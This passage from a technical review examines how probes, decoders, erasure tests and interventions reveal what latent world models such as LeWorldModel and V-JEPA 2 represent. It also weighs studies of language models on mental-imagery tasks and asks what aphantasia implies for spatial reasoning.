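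If the decoder's training minimises squared error, its best output is the average of all the training frames that share a given latent state. Suppose the latent state contains the block's position but nothing about its colour, and consider two sets of training frames:

- **Every block is red.** The decoder learns to paint blocks red. Its pictures are perfect, although the latent state contains no information about colour.
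- **Nine blocks in ten are red and the rest are blue.** With red, green and blue values from 0 to 1, the decoder paints every block (0.9, 0, 0.1), a slightly purplish red. This matches none of them.

If the decoder instead drew the red and blue blocks in their correct colours, the latent state would have to contain those colours or something closely related to them.

A recognisable reconstruction is good evidence about whatever differs between frames. On Push-T, the pictures decoded from LeWorldModel's predictions closely followed the real movements of the dot and the block. The decoder couldn't have placed them correctly just by knowing what a typical frame looks like, so the latent states must contain their positions. If the block's colour never changes, the same pictures provide almost no evidence about whether the latent states contain it.

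The decoded pictures blur the gripper's angle, and the probes could hardly read it either. In OGBench-Cube, even the nonlinear probe reached a correlation of only 0.213 for the gripper's yaw. If a decoder drew a sharp gripper at a definite angle, that angle would probably be a guess based on typical frames.

To separate the two sources of detail, researchers could give objects random colours and check whether the decoder reproduces them in new frames. Training the decoder on red blocks and then showing the model a blue one would not be enough, because the decoder might never have learned to produce blue, even if the latent state contained it.

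### Replacing latent states with symbols

Liu (2026) makes a broader objection to pixel decoders in *Probing the Latent World*. Any tool that learns to generate pictures or text can draw on its own training, so it is hard to tell how much of its output comes from the model under study. Liu instead proposes using a program to sort the latent vectors into a few categories, without labels for what is in the videos.

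Liu tried this on V-JEPA 2, a much larger JEPA trained on over a million hours of internet video. He used 48 short clips of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching. The frozen model turned each clip into 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. A program then learned eight typical vectors, called symbols, and matched each patch's vector to the nearest symbol. If two activities produced different mixtures of symbols, their latent states had to differ.

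All five activities had the same main symbol. It was the most common symbol in nearly every archery clip, about 90% of bowling clips and about 70% of marching clips. Liu reports p-values of about .0001 for the difference between archery and bowling, and less than one in ten billion for the difference between archery and marching.

The p-values are far too small because they treat patches from the same clip as independent evidence, as Liu acknowledges. With about ten clips per activity, the difference between archery and bowling is one clip. For marching, the difference is about three clips in ten against none, which would give a p-value of roughly .21 in a standard exact test. An earlier version of the analysis, which averaged the patches at each moment, found no significant difference between archery and bowling (p = .357).

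Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. Liu chose archery and bowling because people grip the objects differently, but the archery clips are outdoors and the bowling clips indoors, so the symbols might reflect the background. The method also introduces biases by forcing continuous variation into eight groups. His objection to decoders is reasonable, but this experiment reveals little about what V-JEPA 2 represents.

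### Reading what the model had to predict

Tan and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about why a latent state contains some physical quantities but not others. In PokeWorld, their simulation of a robot finger pushing objects, they varied each object's mass, drag and stiffness without changing how it looked. They then trained models with different inputs and prediction targets.

Before probing the models, the researchers trained a separate network to estimate each property directly from the raw observations. This gave them a benchmark for how much the observations reveal. Without it, a low probe score could mean that the camera and sensors had missed the property.

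The table shows R² for linear probes while the finger was touching the object. Every model also had to predict its own future latent states.

| Information received | Extra information predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, touch and finger position | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images, touch and finger position | Touch and finger position | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
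| Benchmark with all the observations | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Giving the model touch as an input did not help probes read stiffness, but training it to predict touch helped a lot. Tan and colleagues explain that stiffness strongly affects the force when the finger hits an object but has little effect on where the object goes. A model that only predicts future latent states can therefore ignore stiffness and still predict almost as well.

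Probe results can exceed the benchmark. A similar network given only the object's path through the images learned nothing about stiffness, but a probe could read stiffness from the model that saw images and predicted touch. That model had the complete images, which may have revealed more about each collision than the path alone.

A world model that never draws pictures can lose spatial information as well. One group of models received only greyscale images and was trained to predict only the next latent state. When the spread-out term had the same weight as in LeWorldModel, a linear probe's R² for the object's position was 0.05. It rose to 0.90 when the models were also trained to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead. With less weight on that term, R² was 0.85 even for next-step prediction, so the time horizon isn't the only factor.

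Nonlinear probes didn't reveal much more than linear ones, and sometimes did worse. In the model that received touch but didn't predict it, the linear probe's R² for mass was 0.21 and the nonlinear probe's was 0.00. A more flexible probe can represent more patterns, but it may fail to learn them from a limited set of examples.

Tan and colleagues found the same effect of prediction in recordings from a real robot. They gave a model camera images, the arm's position and force sensor readings. A probe of the untrained model could read the current force with an R² of 0.91, because the encoder passed much of the sensor data through. Training the model to predict only latent states reduced the score to −0.16. When it also had to predict force and position, the score was 0.88. A high score doesn't prove that a model learned something in training, so researchers should compare it with the score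 of an untrained network.

### Do models that reconstruct pixels do better?

There is no sign so far that learning to reconstruct pixels makes spatial information easier to read. When Tan and colleagues replaced latent prediction with pixel reconstruction in their image-only model, the linear probe's R² fell from 0.95 to 0.69 for position and from 0.78 to 0.50 for velocity. Stiffness remained unreadable. In the model that also predicted touch and finger position, the same change lowered R² only slightly for position, from 0.98 to 0.95, and more for velocity, from 0.78 to 0.65.

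Each reconstruction model was trained only once, and the change also removed the term that spreads out the latent states. The drop might therefore have causes other than pixel reconstruction.

When Maes and colleagues added pixel reconstruction to LeWorldModel's latent prediction, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%, although results with reconstruction varied a good deal between runs. They suggest that the model may have stored visual details that don't help with control. This is plausible, but they report only the success rate, so it isn't clear how the latent states changed.

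Neither experiment measured whether pixel reconstruction preserves more colour or texture in a model's latent states. That would be the most direct test of whether avoiding pixel reconstruction makes those states less picture-like.

### What probes have recovered so far

| Quantity | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Usually good, but can fail with next-step prediction | Nearly perfect | LeWorldModel, Sub-JEPA and Delta-JEPA on simple tasks; PokeWorld for the failure |
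| Angle of a flat block | Fair to nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | LeWorldModel and Sub-JEPA on Push-T |
| Yaw of a cube | Very poor in LeWorldModel, fair in one version of PLDM | Poor in LeWorldModel, good in one version of PLDM | OGBench-Cube |
| Change of position | Fair to nearly perfect | Good to nearly perfect | Four models on Two-Room |
| Stiffness | Moderate if the model predicts touch, otherwise absent | Same | PokeWorld |
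| Colour and texture | Not tested | Not tested | Only surprise tests and decoded pictures |

The last row is the most important gap for anyone looking for picture-like detail. The probes of LeWorldModel, Sub-JEPA and Delta-JEPA targeted positions, angles and movements, while PokeWorld used greyscale images of objects that looked alike. A simple, direct test would be to give each block a random colour that has no effect on how it moves, train a JEPA on the videos, and see whether a probe can read the colour from its latent states. If the probe can, the model has kept something about appearance that it didn't need for predicting motion, although finding out whether the planner uses it would require a separate test.

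## Can language models solve imagery tasks without pictures?

Some can, at least when the problem is described in words. In 2025 the best language models outscored people on a task that psychologists had thought required a mental picture. But those models had also trained on images, so we can't tell from their scores whether they relied on anything learned from pictures. When a spatial problem is presented as a picture, even newer models often do much worse than people.

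### Building an umbrella from letters

The task comes from a 1989 experiment by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. A participant imagines a capital D, turns it 90° to the left, and attaches a capital J to the bottom centre. Turning the D puts its straight side at the bottom and its curve on top, which makes a dome. The J forms a hooked handle below, so the result looks like an umbrella. Neither letter resembles an umbrella by itself, and the answer is hard to guess before the last step.

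McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave this task to people and to language models. They used 12 sets of instructions from the original experiment and wrote 48 new ones, which were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each set had two to four steps. One of the hardest sets describes how to form a computer mouse from an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D.

The 100 human participants each attempted 15 of the 60 items. They listened to recorded instructions, because seeing a printed letter might have influenced the letter they imagined, and they were not allowed to draw. The models received the instructions as text.

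An item can have several reasonable answers, such as balloons, a bouquet or an ice cream for three circles above a "v". McCarty and Morales therefore showed drawings of the finished shapes to 376 other people, who rated how well each drawing represented an answer, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). These raters gave high marks to answers that merely repeated the letters, such as "bd", so the researchers also rated every answer themselves. The final score was the average of the crowd's mean rating and their own, with each counting for half.

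### How the models compared with people

| | Mean score | p-value for the difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | below .0001 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | .0004 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | below .0001 |
| o3 | 3.13 | .0067 |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o4-mini | 2.66 | .441 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | .590 |

McCarty and Morales made 18 comparisons between models and people, so they lowered their significance threshold from .05 to .05 ÷ 18 = .0028. They describe o3 as better than people, but the p-value for that comparison is above the threshold. The tests also seem to treat every answer as independent, although each person gave 15 answers and o3 attempted the same 60 items three times, so the p-values may be too small. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over people is more convincing, at about half a standard deviation.

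People answered "I don't know" 54 times, while the models always offered a guess. This can't explain much of the gap. If all 54 answers received the minimum score, and guesses had scored the same as people's other answers, guessing would have raised the human average by only about 0.07.

People and models can also have similar average scores but different abilities. McCarty and Morales (2026) report in *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* that people and models made very different mistakes on many items. The models agreed with one another more than people did, but individual human answers often received higher ratings. Sometimes a mistake about proportions produced the wrong object, as when a balloon with a string and a bow became a stick figure.

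### Longer reasoning and generated images

Models such as GPT-5 write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much effort the model puts into it. GPT-5 averaged 2.04 at the minimal setting, 2.53 at low, 2.97 at medium and 3.35 at high, going from well below the human average to well above it. The high setting was significantly better than low and minimal, but its advantage over medium was not significant (p = .068).

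McCarty and Morales take the gain from more reasoning as a sign that language may be enough for the task. However, more reasoning also gives a model more computation to update any internal record of the shape, including a spatial one, so the gain doesn't show what form the information takes during the extra steps.

McCarty and Morales also tested whether pictures would help. They had o3 use an image generator to draw the shape at each step and alter the drawing at the next. o3's average score fell significantly, from 3.13 to 2.77. Two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, showed no significant change.

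The drop could mean that pictures don't help o3, or that its pictures were bad. In one item, a butterfly is made from two capital Bs, one mirrored, with a "v" on top for antennae. If the generator fails to mirror the first B, every later drawing will contain the mistake.

In *MentisOculi*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) used five kinds of visual puzzle to test whether models draw bad pictures or fail to use good ones. They found no reliable benefit when models drew their own intermediate pictures. Replacing those pictures with correct ones helped a great deal on a puzzle about fitting shapes into an outline. On two folding puzzles, it only brought the image-generating models level with versions that reasoned in text, and on other puzzles the models still did not reliably beat chance. Bad drawings were therefore part of the problem, but the models also often failed to use correct ones.

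### Vividness and scores among people

If the letter task depends on mental pictures, people with more vivid imagery should do better. Participants in McCarty and Morales's study had ordinary VVIQ scores, averaging 55.8, which did not correlate significantly with performance (r = −0.17, p = .094). The main text calls this a small negative correlation, while the appendix more cautiously reports no correlation. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.03, so a large benefit from vivid imagery is unlikely. But only four participants scored 32 or below, too few to tell how people without imagery would perform.

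One participant had the minimum VVIQ score of 16 and ranked fifth out of 100. This is a striking result, but it settles nothing about aphantasia in general, for several reasons:

- Even if imagery made no difference, a randomly chosen participant would finish in the top five 5% of the time. If lacking imagery were a disadvantage, an unusually able person could still overcome it.
- The rank depends on only 15 items. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.51, so a person's average has a standard error of about 1.51 ÷ √15 = 0.39. A different set of items could easily have moved this participant many places.
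- The only evidence of aphantasia is one online questionnaire, without a second check such as the binocular rivalry test.

The three participants with scores between 17 and 32 ranked 15th, 53rd and 56th. Of the seven who scored 77 or more, three ranked between 18th and 24th, and the other four between 77th and 94th.

### Four ways to reach "umbrella"

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success, and add a possibility based on Phillips's distinction between object imagery and spatial imagery.

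A model could learn from text alone that a D has a straight left side and a curved right side, that a left turn moves the left side to the bottom, and that an umbrella is a dome with a handle. It could then solve the item by working through a chain of statements, which philosophers call propositional reasoning.

**Language informed by pictures.** Training on images may teach a model things that people rarely write down about how letters and umbrellas look. The model might store this knowledge and reason with it in a language-like form.

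A model might form something like an internal image of the D and rotate it. McCarty and Morales doubt this because image generators often make mistakes when they combine parts. But image generators are separate tools, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what happens inside the language model.

**Layout without pictures.** A model could keep track of where the parts of the letters are. Suppose the middle of the D's straight side is at (0, 0). A 90° turn to the left changes each point (x, y) to (−y, x):

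| Part of the D | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the straight side | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Bottom of the straight side | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Furthest point of the curve | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The straight side now lies flat and the curve rises above it. Attaching the J at (0, 0) completes the umbrella without a grid of pixels.

All four methods give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one was used. Layout is also hard to separate from language, because "the curve reaches its highest point at (0, 1)" is itself a statement. The same question arises about people with aphantasia, and their own accounts don't settle it, since some report using words and others report something more spatial.

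### Text prompts and image training

McCarty and Morales argue that the models solved the tasks by manipulating language, since they received no images and there was no reason for them to generate any. But a model trained on both text and images may use what it learned from images even when given only text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found evidence that training on images as well as text affects how a model reasons about text alone. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal representations of text and of images, then removed the direction of that difference from the model's internal space while it answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following written directions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6.

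Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of matching design, lowered its accuracy on written directions by only 2 points. Image training therefore seems to have given Chameleon a new way to handle spatial information. A text-only Qwen model, by contrast, already relied on a similar direction, which image training appears to have strengthened. Removing the direction from Qwen models trained on images also impaired their performance on verbal versions of mental rotation and paper folding.

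Zhang and colleagues say this does not show that the models build an image-like scene. The direction could carry spatial relations that the models learned from pictures but store in some other form.

There is also direct evidence that language models use internal records of position. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), researchers replaced part of a model's internal activity with activity corresponding to a different spatial state, and the model's answers shifted towards the correct answers for that state. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks, while removing unrelated features had almost no effect. This supports the idea that models represent space without pictures, although the records could still consist of statements about position.

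Testing a model that had never trained on images would be the clearest way to find out whether language alone is enough. In the letter study, Qwen 3, the text-only model with a matching image-trained version, had the lowest average (1.58). That version, Qwen 3 VL, averaged 1.99, but the difference was not significant. None of the four openly available models reached the human average, so the study has no clear example of success without image training. These models may have failed because they were less capable overall, so their results don't show that image training is necessary.

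### When the problem comes as a picture

In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) tried to give a model the mental rotation ability they thought it lacked. Each of their 40 problems showed an object made of cubes and three alternatives, and the task was to find the alternative that could not be the same object rotated. People get about 79% of such problems right, and guessing would give 33%. GPT-5.2 got 50% without help.

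The researchers then connected GPT-5.2 to a program that stored each object in three dimensions. The model could send a command such as "left:30", and the program would rotate the object and return a new picture. Over ten runs, accuracy ranged from 50% to 62.5%, so access to the program added at most five correct answers out of 40 and sometimes none. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored slightly lower, at 45% to 52%.

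In another version, GPT-5.2 could reset the objects to a standard view, which made matching objects look identical. Its accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%. It could therefore compare two pictures when the objects were already aligned, but it had trouble working out how to align them. When it saw an object before and after a 15° turn, it named the direction correctly for only one of six turns.

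Hayashi and Hirata use "functional aphantasia" as a metaphor for this deficit, but the metaphor is misleading because people with aphantasia usually solve rotation problems accurately. GPT-5.2 had difficulty recognising how visible objects had moved, which is closer to a problem with perception than to a lack of mental images.

The difference between pictures and words may explain why models did so well with letters. In one puzzle used by Zeller and colleagues, the player has to free a red car from a crowded car park. Models did much worse than people when the puzzle was shown as a picture. When the researchers described each car's position, size and direction in numbers, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people who had seen the picture. The human group was only five PhD students, two of whom co-wrote the study. The models could solve the numerical version as a geometry problem, so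 their success doesn't show that they imagined the car park.

The letter study used models from 2025. Newer models have been tested on other spatial tasks, with mixed results:

- On questions about real scenes in *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. People did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough, because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.
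- In *From Perception to Simulation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 58.93% on a test of spatial simulation, 16% behind people.
- Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RoTA-Bench*, asked models to rotate an object step by step until its outline matched a target. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 17% of 100 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 10%. Twenty students succeeded every time.

The rotation test also shows why matching pictures can be a poor method. Ma and colleagues wrote two simple programs that tried every possible turn before choosing one. The program that always chose the turn bringing the outline closest to the target solved 39 of the 100 tasks, while the one that did the same with the object's true orientation solved all of them. A turn toward the right orientation can temporarily make the outline match less closely, and people were more willing than GPT-5.6-Sol to make such turns.

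### A model that stores position and shape

In *The Missing Root*, Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) gave a language model a store for the positions and shapes of objects, rather than giving it pictures. They cite people with aphantasia and people blind from birth as evidence that spatial understanding doesn't require images. They also say that the brain keeps a non-visual record of coordinates and boundaries in such cases, but the evidence doesn't establish this, since some people with aphantasia may solve spatial problems with words or rules. Their model can still show whether a machine could work from such a record.

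They added the store to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, increasing its size by 4.4%. Each object in the store has 37 numbers. Five describe its pose: two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and its size. The other 32 are a compressed code for its outline. None of the 37 describes colour, texture or lighting.

Suppose a triangle starts at (−0.6, 0), with a cup to its right at (0.2, 0). The prompt describes this scene, tells the model to slide the triangle 0.8 to the right, and asks whether the cup now contains it. The model works as follows:

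1. It creates an entry for each object, with all 37 numbers set to zero.
2. It fills in the positions and shapes from the description.
3. It updates the triangle's horizontal position: −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2.
4. It produces a special marker that blocks its access to all the earlier text, then answers the question from the store.

Without the last step, the model could do the sum in words and ignore the store.

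#### Overriding the store

Magnan and Kozlowski tested whether the model's answers depend on the store by changing its contents just before the model answered. They ran the same 300 new problems with the store unchanged, set to zero and filled with random values.

| Type of question | Normal store | Set to zero | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object from its shape | 100% | 0% | 0% |
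| Relative position and nearest object | 98% | 54% | 57% |
| Contact and gaps between outlines | 55% | 30% | 26% |
| Puzzles with several conditions | 64% | 41% | 39% |
| All questions | 71% | 38% | 36% |

A separate set of 200 problems described layouts only in relative terms, such as one object being left of another. The model answered every yes-or-no question correctly with the normal store, but did no better than chance (about 50%) when the researchers set the store to zero or randomised it.

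The answers clearly depend on the store, but the design makes this almost inevitable because the store is the model's only source for the objects' positions once it loses access to the text. The test confirms that the block works and that the model can read the store. It doesn't show that a model would use such a store if it still had access to the text.

Zeros and random values also destroy the scene, so they can't show how precisely the model follows it. A more informative test would move only the triangle, for example to (−0.8, 0), and check whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

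Even with the normal store, the model answered only 55% of questions about contact and gaps correctly. Supplying the exact positions and shapes raised this to just 58%, so the main difficulty was reading fine geometry from the store, not recording it. The model also works only in two dimensions and builds its shapes from a library of about 50 basic outlines. It could give a croissant a suitable crescent shape even though the word was not in its spatial training, but it could not produce a good heart or spoon because the library had nothing similar.

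## Does aphantasia undermine probes that look for picture-like detail?

Aphantasia only partly undermines probes that look for picture-like detail. It is a good reason not to treat such detail as a requirement for spatial reasoning, in people or in machines, but it doesn't show that a particular world model lacks the detail or doesn't use it. To find that out, researchers have to change the model's internal states and see whether its behaviour changes.

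### The argument step by step

The case against these probes would run as follows:

1. People with aphantasia report no voluntary visual images.
2. Most of them solve spatial problems such as mental rotation about as accurately as typical imagers.
3. Therefore, people can reason about space without picture-like detail.
4. If people can do this, a world model can too.
5. Therefore, picture-like detail plays no part in a world model's spatial reasoning.
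6. Therefore, a probe that looks for picture-like detail is looking for the wrong thing.

Premises 1 and 2 are fairly secure, although people with aphantasia are often slower and many of the studies are small.

Premise 3 doesn't follow from the findings on aphantasia, because people can lack the experience of an image and still have the information. For example, Chang and colleagues could tell from activity in early visual cortex which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. People blind from birth are better evidence for the premise, since they show the usual results on rotation tasks.

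Premise 4 is true in the sense that a machine can do some spatial reasoning without colours or textures. Magnan and Kozlowski's language model answered questions from a store of positions and outlines that contained neither. But we can't infer how one machine works from a method that some people use or that engineers built into another machine. Some people with aphantasia seem to rely on words or rules, whereas a JEPA trained only on video has no words to use and learns about space only from images.

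A JEPA isn't trained to produce images, but it can still retain a good deal about appearance. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, made versions of video clips that differed in features such as hue, brightness and object colour. A linear probe of V-JEPA 2 identified which of four versions the model had been given 97.7% of the time. The figure was 95.3% for a model trained to reconstruct missing pixels, a difference within the margin of error. Simple pixel statistics gave 79.1%. V-JEPA 2 clearly retained information about appearance without being trained to reconstruct pixels, but the two models differ in design as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

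Premise 5 moves from the claim that a world model can do without picture-like detail to the claim that it does without it, which doesn't follow. A world model might use colour to keep track of which block is which, even if another model could manage with positions alone.

Whether a probe targets the wrong thing also depends on its purpose. A researcher who wants to know what a model retains can probe for colour without assuming that the model needs it.

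The argument does rule out one requirement, that a world model must contain pictures before we accept that it represents space. Accurate performance by people with aphantasia is also not good evidence for Luo, Gao and Deng's view that world models should keep fine-grained perceptual content.

### Found or not found, used or not used

A probe may or may not find picture-like detail, and the model's behaviour may or may not depend on such detail. These four combinations support different conclusions.

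| | Behaviour depends on the detail | Behaviour doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe finds it** | The model contains the detail and uses it for this task. Another model might not need it. | The model contains the detail but doesn't need it for this task. It may matter for others. |
| **Probe doesn't find it** | The probe missed it, and researchers should try another probe. | There is no sign that pictures matter here. The model may still represent layout, which needs its own test. |

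Researchers can sometimes detect use without finding the detail first. They could repaint a block, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the model predicts a different path for it. If it does, colour or something linked to colour affects the forecast. (An unfamiliar colour might also confuse the encoder about the block's position, so the new colour should be one that the model met in training.)

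A probe's failure to find picture-like detail is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it, and even weaker evidence that the model has no world model. Sometimes the detail is there but the decoder fails to recover it. When researchers decoded video frames from V-JEPA 2's latent states, the robot and the objects came out well but the background was blurred. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) attributes part of the blur to the deliberately simple decoder.

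Finding picture-like detail in a model doesn't show that the detail drives the model's reasoning. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a planner built on LeWorldModel. A decoder could draw accurate frames from the model's latent states, and fairly accurate ones from its predictions, but the planner still often failed to control the scene, probably because of how it chose and timed its intermediate goals.

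Whether a model uses information also depends on which part of the system reads it. Tan and colleagues trained a model on extra targets that made an object's mass easier to read, raising a linear probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48. The model's forecasts of a push then changed with mass at 23% of the correct rate, up from 5%, but their overall error did not fall. They then froze the model and trained new forecasting networks on its latent states. A network trained to predict future latent states had an error of 0.34, while one trained directly on the effect of the push had an error of 0.19. The latent states contained useful information that a forecaster trained in the usual way did not use.

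### Control tasks

Before asking whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers need to know that the probe didn't learn the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this while studying ELMo, an early language model. One set of probes had to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, the researchers gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. They then calculated:

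selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A small nonlinear network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The network was barely more accurate than the linear probe but much better at memorising, so its high score was weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy fell only to 97.2% and selectivity rose to 16.6.

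*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects that random labels create an unnatural task that a pure memoriser would do best. Researchers still use control tasks in 2026, adapting them to the shortcut they are worried about. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives the same random label to every state at a given point in a chain of reasoning, because a probe might do well just by detecting how far along the chain a state is.

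A colour probe can score well just by recognising the object. If the cup is always red and the box is always blue, a probe that can tell a cup from a box will get every colour right. To check for this, researchers could give each object a random label and see how well the same kind of probe learns those labels. If it reaches 95%, a score of 97% on colour is little evidence that the model represents colour. Testing the colour probe on a blue cup and a red box would be better.

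### Erasing colour and erasing position

Control tasks can show that information is really in the model, but not that the model uses it. An erasure test removes the information and measures what the model can still do. Suppose a linear probe reads a quantity from the latent state z along a single direction w, scaled to length 1. To erase what it reads:

z′ = z − (w · z)w

Researchers then train a new probe on z′, because another direction may contain a copy of the information. They repeat the process until no new probe does better than chance. They also have to erase the information from the goal state and each predicted state, or the planner could recover it.

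The following results are invented. A robot has to push a block to a target, the blocks come in four colours, and the planner attempts 100 trials in each condition.

| | Colour probe (accuracy) | Position probe (R²) | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 98% | 0.99 | 90% |
| Colour erased | 25% | 0.98 | 89% |
| Position erased | 97% | 0.02 | 7% |
| Same number of random directions erased | 97% | 0.98 | 89% |

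Before the erasure, a probe could read colour almost perfectly, yet the robot does about as well without it. Erasing position ruins planning. Removing any part of a latent state might do some damage, but the last row shows that random damage has little effect here. With 100 trials per condition, the margin of error on such a difference is about 8 percentage points, so colour could still contribute a little.

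The planner's cost function explains how colour can be present but make no difference. Suppose the latent state has one number for position and one for colour:

cost = (distance from target position)² + (difference from goal colour)²

The block is red, but the goal picture shows a blue one, and the two colours are 2 units apart. Push A would leave the block on the target, while push B would leave it 2 units away.

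| | With colour | Without colour |
|---|---|---|
| Push A | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 |
| Push B | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 |

Colour adds 4 to both costs because no push can change it, so the planner chooses A with or without colour information. If the task were to move a blue block on a table that also held a red one, erasing colour could make the planner push the wrong block. The result of an erasure test therefore applies only to the tasks tested.

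### Interventions on real models

*Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) reports something close to an erasure test on LeWorldModel. Jang and Ryoo left the encoder and predictor unchanged but made the planner compare states using only some of the 192 directions in the latent space. On most of the six tasks, a small number of directions worked as well as all 192, although Push-T needed the full set. On three navigation tasks, the planner did better with fewer directions, by up to 54.7 percentage points when it had to plan further ahead.

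Jang and Ryoo conclude that the latent states contain much that is irrelevant to planning. Part of their evidence is that randomly chosen directions worked about as well as the full set on most tasks. But each random direction mixes everything in the latent state, including position, so this result may only show that the planner needs just a rough measure of distance. The improvement in navigation is better evidence, since random directions did not produce it.

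Neither result shows that the planner ignored appearance. The researchers kept the directions that were easiest to predict over time, so their method would probably tend to keep a block's colour, which is very easy to predict if it never changes.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a clearer case of information that a probe can find but that seems to matter little. It examined a small network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about a puzzle from the network's internal states, but removing the directions the probes had found changed the network's behaviour about as little as removing random ones. Changing the whole internal state had much larger effects.

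#### Motion in a video model

A model can spread the same information over many dimensions of its activations. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 does this with a ball's direction of motion. They trained a linear probe to read the direction, removed the dimensions it used, and repeated this until new probes failed. They had to remove about 40 to 80 dimensions, depending on the layer. Removing only one or two would have left the information almost intact, so an erasure test that stops early can wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use the information.

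The researchers also tried to change the encoded direction of motion instead of erasing it. They took videos of balls moving in eight directions and altered the latent states so that each ball should appear to be moving at 90°. They measured the result with a separate probe, trained on different videos. Before the change, its readings were 82.9° from the target on average. Altering the latent-space directions found by one to five probes still left an error of more than 50°, but altering those found by 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°. This is good evidence that the researchers found the code for direction of motion. But they measured success with another probe rather than the model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the code.

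In another experiment, Joseph and colleagues interfered with the model's attention, the mechanism by which each patch of the video draws on information from other patches. In the layers about a third of the way through the network, they stopped patches from drawing on their neighbours in space, time or both. They then used probes to measure what information remained. One task was to tell physically possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. Guessing would score 50% on this task. Another task was to classify ordinary photographs.

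| Attention blocked | Direction of motion (R²) | Possible or impossible | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 time step away | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Blocking attention across time reduced accuracy on physics judgements almost to chance but had little effect on recognising photographs. Most of the information about appearance survived, but it wasn't enough to tell possible events from impossible ones. Photograph scores also fell, to 25.6%, when the researchers blocked attention over six time steps, so the two abilities aren't completely separate.

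The table also suggests that the model doesn't use the direction of motion to judge events. When attention was blocked over three time steps, a probe could still read direction well, but the model's judgements were near chance. Its judgements were better when attention was blocked in both space and time, even though direction was almost unreadable. Joseph and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that the parts of the latent space used by the two kinds of probe overlapped no more than random parts would. They see this as evidence against the model having a compact physics engine of the kind Ullman and colleagues attribute to people. The model may make reasonable physical judgements without having a single record of motion for a probe to find.

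### When better readings don't help

If a model's reasoning depended mainly on how much a probe could read from its latent states, making those states more readable should improve its forecasts and plans. *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that handled objects such as blocks, cans and erasers. The paper compared three versions of LeWorldModel. The first learned only from images and actions. The second also had to output the objects' true positions and orientations from its latent state. The third, called JEPA-x, had a second encoder during training that received the true physical state, and each encoder's predictions had to match the future states produced by both encoders.

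To measure how predictable the latent states were, the researchers froze each encoder, threw away its predictor and trained a new one. They report how far the new predictor's predictions drifted from the true latent states, relative to a baseline prediction of no change.

| | Position (R²) | Drift (lower is better) | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.978 | 0.361 | 53.6% |
| Also outputs the physical state | 0.991 | 0.373 | 53.7% |
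| JEPA-x | 0.978 | 0.104 | 78.2% |

Training the model to output the physical state made position easier to read but didn't improve forecasts or planning. Position was no easier to read from JEPA-x than from the original model, yet JEPA-x forecast and planned much better. The improvement came from something about how its latent states change over time, which the position probe couldn't detect.

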